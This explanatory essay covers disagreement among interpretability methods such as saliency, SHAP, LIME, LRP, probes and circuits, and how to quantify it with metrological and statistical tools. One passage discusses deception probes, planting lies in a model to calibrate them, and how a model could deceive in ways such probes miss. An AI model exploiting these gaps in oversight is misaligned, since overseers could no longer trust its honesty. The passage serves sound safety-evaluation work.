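# Disagreement among interpretability methods as a problem of measurement agreement

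## What do interpretability methods measure?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, which a training procedure tunes on data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not specify how the trained network processes an input, and nobody can work this out by reading the numbers directly. Interpretability methods present part of that process in a form people can inspect, such as a score for each word in a prompt or a diagram of the components that carry out one task.

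*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, arranges the methods along a spectrum from correlation to causation. Attribution and probing locate relevant information. Mechanistic analysis, including the study of circuits, traces how a computation produces a behaviour.

Different interpretability methods often produce different results for the same model, and usually there is no independent record of the correct result. Clinicians and physicists have had the same problem with their instruments, and metrology, the science of measurement, has precise terms for it. Applying those terms requires knowing each method's input, its output and the unit of that output.

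### Attribution methods

An attribution method takes a trained model $f$ and one input $x$, and returns one number for each feature of the input. A feature might be a pixel, a word or a column in a medical record. The output $f(x)$ is a single number, typically the score the model gives to one class or one candidate word before it converts its scores into probabilities.

The simplest such method is the gradient, which researchers call saliency when they draw it as a heatmap over an image:

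$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of a model's output $f$ with respect to feature $i$ measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Its unit is output per unit of input, so if $f$ is a risk score and the feature is a patient's age, the gradient is in points per year.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, giving $x_i g_i$. The years cancel, so the result is in points. For a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the sum. For a nonlinear model, it extrapolates from the slope at a single input and can be badly wrong.

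Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU is a common building block that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it gets there at $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

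$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They have the same unit as the output, and each is a contribution relative to the baseline.

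Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In words: let the features arrive one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the family of methods that applies this to machine learning. A network cannot run with a hole in its input, so the analyst has to decide what an absent feature looks like. It can take a baseline value, a value from other records in the data, or a value that is plausible given the features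 still present. The scores then sum to the gap between this prediction and the prediction with every feature absent. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and beyond about twenty features most SHAP software estimates the values from a random sample of sets. (Decision trees are an exception, since their structure allows an exact shortcut.)

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, so for the same input and baseline their attributions add up to the same total, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values credit each feature with ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

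LIME takes a statistical route. It creates many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features remain, $x_z$ is the matching altered input, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions, in units of output per feature switched on. LIME's usual weights do not give exact Shapley values, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, that one particular choice of weights, with no penalty, makes the fit calculate them exactly.

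Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backward through the network. It starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and hands it down layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the basic rule each unit passes relevance to the units below in proportion to what they fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit holds relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores are in the unit of the output. Variants of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently or absorb a little relevance for numerical stability. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the units), the basic rule gives the same numbers as gradient times input,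 an equivalence that Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use to group the two methods together.

Two toy models illustrate the differences. In the first, a risk score rises by 0.1 point for each year of age, and the patient is 70 in a population with an average age of 60. The second is the product model $f = x_1 x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey use as a running example. Its output at the input (2, 3) is 6.

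| Method | Score for age | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 point per year | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 7 points | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline of zeros | 7 points | 3 and 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline of age 60 or (2, 0) | 1 point | 0 and 6 |
| LIME, absent features set to zero, equal weights, no penalty | 7 points | 3 and 3 |

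Every number in the table is arithmetically correct. The gradient ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, and integrated gradients with the baseline (2, 0) gives $x_1$ a score of zero because $x_1$ does not differ from its baseline value. LIME's scores also depend on its weights. If the fit gives almost no weight to the copy with both features switched off, the scores for the product model move from 3 and 3 towards 6 and 6.

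### Probes and circuits

Attribution methods score the input. Probes look at the activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce while it processes an input. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without some concept, say true and false statements, records the activations $h$ at one layer for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual choice is linear:

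$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ is the probe direction, and $b$ sets the threshold. For a new input, the probe returns a probability between 0 and 1. Its accuracy is the percentage of labelled inputs held out from training that it classifies correctly. Both numbers describe what a classifier can decode from the activations. The network may carry the information without using it, so Barez and colleagues class ordinary probing as correlational evidence. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

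Circuit analysis tests a network's components by changing their activations. A circuit is a subset of components that, according to the analyst, carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyst replaces one component's activations with those from a different input (patching) or removes them (ablation). If this disrupts the behaviour, the component is a candidate for the circuit. A common check is to leave the candidates alone, replace the activations of all other components, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

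Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the number at the end of such an experiment an explicit definition, as an expected score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In symbols, for a circuit $C$:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; a \sim I}\,\big[s(C; x, a)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $I$ is the distribution of interventions, and $s$ is a bounded score, for example 1 if the model still produces the right word and 0 otherwise. With this 0-or-1 score, $F$ is the fraction of cases in which the circuit suffices. Using different sentences or replacing activations in a different way changes what $F$ measures, even for the same circuit in the same model.

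### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang in a room, and the owner wants to know the air temperature in the middle of the room at noon. That temperature is the measurand, which the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured" and calls for to be specified in detail. For example, a steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so if the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, anyone who measures the rod at 23 °C must correct the reading.

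Let the air be at 19.0 °C. Thermometer A reads 21.0, 21.1 and 20.9 in quick succession, and thermometer B reads 18.1, 19.9 and 19.0. Each reading is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{reading} = \text{true value} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}$$

Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next, and B has a lot of it. Systematic error stays constant or changes predictably. A's readings are always about two degrees too high, and an estimate of that offset is called the instrument's bias. Averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of readings, so the average of many B readings can be accurate, but the average of A's readings will still be about two degrees too high.

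Repeatability is how closely readings agree when the same person uses the same instrument in the same way over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the person, place or instrument changes. To test the repeatability of an interpretability method, an analyst reruns it under the same settings with fresh samples or a new random seed. To test reproducibility, another analyst repeats the work with different settings or software.

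Validity is whether an instrument measures what people say it measures. Thermometer A may read high because the manufacturer printed its scale two degrees too high, in which case the owner can subtract two from each reading. But if A reads high because it hangs on a chimney, it is measuring the temperature of the bricks rather than the air. The error then depends on the fire, so no fixed correction will work.

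*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) contrasts physical instruments, which measure a quantity defined independently of any particular device, with measuring functions learned through training. Temperature, for example, is defined independently of any thermometer. A probe is a learned measuring function. Its developers may call it a deception probe, but the labelled examples and the training procedure determine what it responds to, and other reasonable choices would have produced a different probe.

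A method can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. Computing the gradient involves no sampling, so the same model and input give the same value every time. In the one-variable network, that value is 0 at $x = 2$. This is correct as a measurement of local sensitivity, but it is off by the entire output as a measurement of how much $x$ contributed compared with a baseline of 0. Rerunning the method would not reveal the error.

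JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the vagueness that remains because any definition of a measurand contains only so much detail, and treats it as the lowest uncertainty any measurement can achieve. "The importance of this word to the prediction" has high definitional uncertainty because it doesn't specify the baseline. JCGM also reserves the term "measurement" for properties that have a magnitude. A list of components has no magnitude, so in a circuit analysis the score $F$ is a measurement in the strict sense, while the circuit itself is closer to a classification. Comparing two circuits will therefore need different arithmetic from comparing two temperatures.

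### Comparisons with itself, with another method and with a known truth

Bland and Altman (1986) wrote *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* for doctors who wanted to replace an old instrument with a new one. They distinguished three exercises that are easy to confuse.

Comparing a method with itself means measuring the same thing repeatedly. This requires no second instrument or known answer, but it reveals only random error. Random error limits how closely two methods can agree. If two methods have independent random errors with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$, even if neither is biased. For the thermometers, whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.9 degrees, this is about 0.9 degrees. Bland and Altman point out that even a perfect new method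 will disagree with an erratic old one.

Comparing two methods can reveal only their bias relative to each other. If thermometer A reads two degrees higher than thermometer B on average, the readings don't show which one is off. If both hung on a warm chimney, they would agree, but both would read too high.

Finding the error itself requires calibration, which means comparing a method with a known truth. For example, you can calibrate the thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which is at 0 °C. The equivalent for a neural network is a reference case, a model or input that researchers have built so that they know the right answer in advance.

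These comparisons support different claims about safety. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model does not deceive its users, and the evidence is a deception probe whose readings stayed low across ten thousand test conversations. The developer could retrain the probe with new random seeds and fresh examples. If the readings vary widely, that alone undermines the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which treats the search for circuits as statistical estimation, warns that unstable results can give unjustified confidence in a model's safety. If the readings are stable, they were not produced by chance, but a probe that responds to evasive wording rather than deception could be just as stable.

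A second method, such as a circuit analysis of the same conversations, might contradict the probe's results. If so, either at least one method measures deception incorrectly, or the two measure different things that are both called deception. If the results agree, an error specific to one method is less likely, but agreement would not reveal an error that both share.

The developer could test the claim more directly by training a model to lie on cue and counting how often the probe detects the lies. This gives a detection rate for that kind of lie in that model. Applying the rate to a different model assumes that deception nobody planted would look the same internally, which the count cannot test. This assumption matters most for claims that something is absent. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural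 tests can only confirm presence, but they also describe mechanistic explanations as often incomplete. A low reading on a calibrated probe may mean that the model is honest, or that it deceives in a way the calibration cases did not include.

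## How far do saliency, SHAP and LRP disagree about the same prediction?

Researchers can work out by hand how attribution methods differ on a model with two features, but for a trained network with dozens or thousands of features, they have to run several methods on the same predictions and score how well the results match. Neely and colleagues did this for language tasks in *Order in the Court* (2021). Other researchers had judged attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, by whether they ranked the words in the same order as an attribution method. Neely and colleagues tested whether the attribution methods agreed with one another.

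"Order in the Court: Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement" compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, two approximations of SHAP for neural networks, and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that uses a baseline. It tested them on a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer, using tasks that involved either a single text or a pair. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In most cases none of the methods agreed, which weakened the case for judging one method by its correlation with another.

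According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Krishna and colleagues then coined the name "the disagreement problem". Their 2022 study, revised in 2024, is still the usual point of reference. It began by interviewing 25 data scientists, 84% of whom regularly met conflicting explanations in their work. Almost all (96%) said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. Even the units can differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME on tabular data, the SHAP values are in units of probability while the LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature. The interviewees instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

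### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned those answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top $k$ features of each explanation, by absolute size. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two top-$k$ sets, the simplest measure is

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

The next three keep the same denominator and count only the shared features that also pass a further test. The last two measures use the order of all the features, or of any set the user cares about. One is Spearman's rank correlation,

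$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. (This form assumes no ties.)

A made-up loan application has five features. Method A gives income +9, debt −7, savings +5, age +3 and years in the job +1. Method B gives income +8, debt +6, years in the job +5, savings +4 and age +2. With $k = 4$, the measures are as follows.

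| Measure | What it counts | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-$k$ lists | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's $\rho$ over all five features | 0.70 |
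| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.80 |

The same pair of explanations therefore scores between 0.25 and 0.80, depending on the measure. The two rankings look fairly similar, but the applicant's debt counts against the loan in A and in favour of it in B. Only the two measures that use signs reflect this difference. Rank agreement also gives no credit for a feature that ranks third in one explanation and fourth in the other. In the revised study, Krishna and colleagues tried a version that gives partial credit for near misses and found higher agreement.

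### Tables, text and images

The experiments covered six methods, which make 15 pairs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, alter the model's inputs without using its internals. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. For the methods that use samples, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so poor repeatability is unlikely to account for the results.

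Two of the four datasets, COMPAS and German Credit, were tables. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by seven features, including age, sex, race and number of prior offences, and the models predicted whether a commercial tool had rated a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty features. Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network on each table. The tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain their predictions.

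For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Averages over all defendants were less extreme and varied by measure. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the rest. Feature agreement was higher partly because two top-five lists drawn from seven features must share at least three, so it could not fall below 0.6 on COMPAS. The figures therefore need a correction for chance before they can be compared across datasets.

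The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. This held for every measure and for both models that have gradients. One would expect this from their formulas, since the first two methods measure sensitivity and the other two measure contributions.

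Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit, and also for the neural network compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggested that more features leave more room for rankings to differ, but their later test only weakly supports this. They added two larger tables, one with 128 features, and found no drastic change in agreement overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest table.

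The text data came from AG News, a collection of news articles that a recurrent network sorted into four topics with about 91% accuracy. Krishna and colleagues treated each word as a feature and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was under 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten positions held the same word on both lists. Feature agreement was higher and reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input. The gradient-based methods correlated more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. LIME's rank correlations with other methods were roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

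The image experiment used ResNet-18, a standard object-recognition network, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, with outlines taken from human annotations, and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, effectively zero, and other gradient-based pairs had similarly low correlations.

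Krishna and colleagues read the contrast as a sign that agreement depends on how finely one divides the image. That is plausible, but different methods scored regions and pixels, so the contrast could also come from the methods themselves. Adding up the gradient-based scores within each region and comparing the totals would separate the two explanations.

### How practitioners chose between explanations

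In an online study, a second group of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. The explanations were bar charts of all seven features, and participants rated how far the two charts in each pair agreed. Of their answers, 4% were "completely agree", 28% "mostly agree", 50% "mostly disagree" and 18% "completely disagree". For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best, so randomly chosen defendants would probably have shown less agreement. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad found some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with integrated gradients found disagreement, which matches the computed measures.

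Participants who saw a conflict had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they said it depends, but when they chose, they often favoured KernelSHAP. The most common reason (36%) was that SHAP suits tabular data better, followed by familiarity (25%) and a belief that SHAP is the better algorithm overall (14%). When asked how they settle such conflicts in their own work, half described rules of thumb, such as preferring the method that is easier to implement, better documented or more recently published. Another 36% had no clear way to settle them, and the remaining 14% proposed measuring how well each explanation matches the model.

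Only that last group proposed checking the explanation against the model. Good documentation doesn't show whether a defendant's age or criminal record drove this score, though it may be a sensible reason to adopt the software.

### LRP and the COMPAS comparison repeated

Krishna and colleagues did not test LRP, but their COMPAS network used ReLU units, so basic LRP would have matched gradient times input, apart from bias terms. Their results for gradient times input, which were close to integrated gradients and far from saliency, are therefore a rough guide to how basic LRP would have compared.

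Koenen and Wright provide more direct evidence. They repeated the COMPAS comparison with a larger set of methods for neural networks. The methods again disagreed about how the features ranked within each defendant's explanation. But when Koenen and Wright took one feature at a time and compared its scores across defendants, the scores were highly correlated between methods that go beyond the plain gradient.

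Both results can hold at once. In the risk model with 0.1 point per year of age, a baseline of zero gives age a score of 7 for a patient of 70 and 5 for a patient of 50. A baseline of 60 gives 1 and −1. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly across patients. But if blood pressure scores 2 points for the older patient under either baseline, age ranks first with the baseline of zero and second with the baseline of 60. Koenen and Wright conclude that differing baselines cause most of the disagreement and that the methods are more consistent than rankings suggest, but someone reading a single patient's explanation sees only the ranking.

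They also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. The outcome was a sum of twelve separate effects plus noise, and each effect was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained networks on this data 200 times for each setting and correlated each method's scores with the true contributions across 1,000 test cases. The results for LRP depended on the rule. The basic rule, and a variant that absorbs a little relevance for stability, did nearly as well as integrated gradients and the Shapley-based methods on linear effects, but both were much less accurate and less stable on non-linear effects. A third variant, which weights positive and negative relevance differently, performed close to chance on non-linear effects.

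When features were centred on zero, most of the methods gave similar results, except for plain gradients and the third variant of LRP. Part of the disagreement in practice may therefore come from how an analyst scales the data before training. However, Koenen and Wright's simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, which is rarely true of real data. On the product model $x_1x_2$, where the features interact, even gradient times input and integrated gradients give different scores.

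### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons often come from medical imaging, where the usual method is Grad-CAM. It uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late layer and produces a smooth, coarse heatmap. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a small pilot on images of blood smears, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Turning each heatmap into a highlighted area lets researchers calculate the Jaccard index, known in image research as intersection over union.

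| Pair | Jaccard index | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped more with the human-marked parasites (0.79 for one species and 0.73 for the other) than with the heatmaps from LIME or SHAP. In one image, the average overlap between methods fell to 0.29. Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP's scores were spread over the whole image. The pilot's rule would send such a case to a human reviewer, which seems a sensible use of disagreement even when nobody knows which heatmap is right.

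The methods agreed less on chest X-rays. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the highest-scoring pixels from the same three methods and found consistently low overlap, whatever share of the pixels was counted as highest-scoring. All three methods also often missed the areas that annotators had marked as clinically relevant.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another malaria study, mapped where pairs of methods agree and disagree within a cell image. For one network, Grad-CAM and the similar Score-CAM agreed on the middle of the parasite and differed around its edge. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which score pixels, agreed and disagreed in scattered specks that resembled random noise. A doctor could tolerate disagreement about where a region ends, but the scattered kind is hard to interpret.

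For tabular data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit risk, using overall feature rankings rather than explanations of single predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but Kendall's tau for the order of those eight was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh for SHAP. SHAP rankings for five different models had an average tau of 0.78. Changing the method apparently altered the ranking more than changing the model did, but a tau based on eight features is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

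The choice of model can also change an explanation a great deal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) applied SHAP to 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. SHAP's ranking of two nearly interchangeable measurements, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei, flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In image networks, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM heatmaps correlated only moderately between architectures, and much less than within one architecture.

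Elangovan and Ting (2026) study the two influences together in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They did this with LayerCAM and again with Grad-CAM++, both relatives of Grad-CAM, on the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. The figures are the average Jaccard index between the earlier and later heatmaps, so a higher number means a more stable explanation.

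| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. On COVID-19 images, the index for InceptionV3 drops from 0.720 to 0.404 when the method changes. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stable explanations has to name the attribution method or hold under several, and they want regulators to require this of medical AI. Otherwise, a developer could report whichever method gives the better number. Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a "complete architectural reversal", since ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods. They also tested only two closely related methods, so the experiment does not show how SHAP or LRP would rank the networks.

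Recent evidence of this kind is scarcer for language models. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley values for pairs of words. This is in line with the 2021 results, but it comes from a preliminary look at selected sentences. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had chatbots explain their own decisions about whether two database records describe the same thing. Each model scored the importance of the features and also proposed changes that would reverse its answer. The two kinds of explanation agreed little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and more for Claude-4.6. Because these are the models' own accounts of their decisions, they may be wrong for different reasons than SHAP or LRP explanations.

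### Findings that recur across data types

Methods agree more about which features matter than about their order. This holds for data on defendants and loan applicants, for news articles and for regions of photographs. Part of this gap follows from how the measures are defined, because rank agreement can never exceed feature agreement. That does not explain the credit-risk result, since its tau covers only features that both methods placed in the top ten.

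On tables and text, methods with similar formulas tend to agree more with each other than with other methods. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if saliency and KernelSHAP agreed, because they calculate different quantities. The pattern doesn't hold for single pixels, where even gradient-based methods can give unrelated results.

The level of agreement between any two methods varies from case to case. Spearman's $\rho$ between LIME and SHAP was 0.90 on regions of everyday photographs, 0.48 on blood smears, and 0.52 on the shared features of the credit-risk rankings. An analyst therefore has to run both methods on a new model to find out whether their explanations agree.

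## How should agreement between methods be calculated?

The right statistic for comparing several methods on the same predictions depends on whether the methods return a list of selected features, a ranking or a set of scores. The usual statistics come mostly from psychology and medicine, where they were often used to compare human raters. They are calculated the same way for attribution methods, but some of their assumptions need to be rechecked.

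### Selected features

Suppose two methods each pick their top $k$ of $d$ features, and $A$ is the fraction of features the two lists share. If the lists were random, the expected value of $A$ would be $k/d$, because each feature on the second list would have probability $k/d$ of being on the first. For the top 5 of the 7 COMPAS features, that is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, faced the same problem when comparing the feature sets that a selection procedure picked on repeated runs. Her index divides the overlap beyond chance by the largest value it could have:

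$$\frac{A - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

Corrected for chance, an overlap of 0.80 on COMPAS becomes (0.80 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.30. For a single defendant, this overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because two random top-five lists overlap by at least 0.80 more than half the time. Of the 21 possible lists, one shares all five features with a given list, ten share four and ten share three. In the news articles, where the top 11 words were about a quarter of the text, the raw overlap of 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input becomes 0.48. This is higher than the corrected COMPAS figure, although the raw overlap was lower.

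This index is a special case of Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the fraction of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the fraction on which they would agree if they sorted independently but used each category as often as they actually did. For attribution methods, the items are the $d$ features and the categories are "in the top $k$" and "not in the top $k$". Each list has $k(1-A)$ features that the other lacks, and each of these is a disagreement, so

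$$1 - p_o = \frac{2k(1-A)}{d}, \qquad 1 - p_e = 2\,\frac{k}{d}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)$$

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e} = 1 - \frac{1-A}{1-k/d} = \frac{A - k/d}{1-k/d}$$

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the assumptions behind kappa, including that the raters work independently and that their observed category frequencies determine chance agreement. The second assumption suits top-$k$ lists because the analyst sets $k$. But the correction also treats every feature as equally likely to appear in a random list. If two of the seven columns barely vary, almost any method will leave them out, and kappa will be high even if the methods agree about little else. A stricter estimate of chance agreement comes from comparing method A's list for one defendant with method B's list for a different defendant. Overlap beyond that level reflects agreement about the particular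 prediction.

The Jaccard index does not correct for chance. When Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of features, the Jaccard index rose as the lists got longer, while her chance-corrected index stayed near zero. Similarly, if two heatmaps each highlight a random tenth of an image, their Jaccard index will be about 0.05, but if each highlights a random three-quarters, it will be about 0.60. The Jaccard index of 0.63 between Grad-CAM and LIME on blood smears is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the highlighted areas.

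Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures of how well feature sets match, and none had all five properties they considered essential, such as a correction for chance and the ability to handle lists of different lengths. Their own measure does:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\sum_f s_f^2}{\bar{k}\,(1-\bar{k}/d)}$$

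where $\bar{k}$ is the average length of the lists and $s_f^2$ is the sample variance of a variable that equals 1 when a list includes feature $f$ and 0 when it doesn't. A feature that every list includes, or that every list omits, adds nothing to the sum. For two lists of equal length the formula gives Kuncheva's index again.

### Several methods and missing answers

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of methods, even if some of them have no answer for some items. Gaps of this kind are common in interpretability. For example, a comparison that includes a random forest will have no integrated gradients for its predictions. The definition is

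$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between values that different methods give the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between values drawn at random from the whole pool.

The analyst has to choose a difference function, which measures how much two values disagree. For categories, the difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is the squared difference. For ranks, it depends on how many of the pooled values lie between the two. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing values. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as interval scores. It rises because most of the mismatched values were close together. Since the same data can give different alphas, a reported alpha is incomplete without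 the difference function used to calculate it.

With two methods and two categories, alpha is close to kappa, but it pools the category frequencies of both methods and adjusts for small samples. For example, two COMPAS lists that share four of their five features have an alpha of 0.35 and a kappa of 0.30. The difference shrinks as the number of features grows.

Fleiss' kappa also works for many raters, but it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which matches statistics to study designs, calls it an error to use unweighted kappa on ordered categories. It recommends either a weighted kappa, which counts larger differences more heavily, or the ordinal form of alpha.

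### Rankings

For $m$ methods that each rank the same $d$ features, Kendall's W measures how far apart the features' total ranks are. If $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that feature $i$ receives and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. In the loan example, the two methods' ranks for the five features add up to 2, 4, 7, 9 and 8. The squared deviations of these sums from their average of 6 total 34, so W is 12 × 34/(4 × 120) = 0.85.

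That sounds better than the Spearman correlation of 0.70 for the same rankings, but the two numbers carry the same information. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of methods is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

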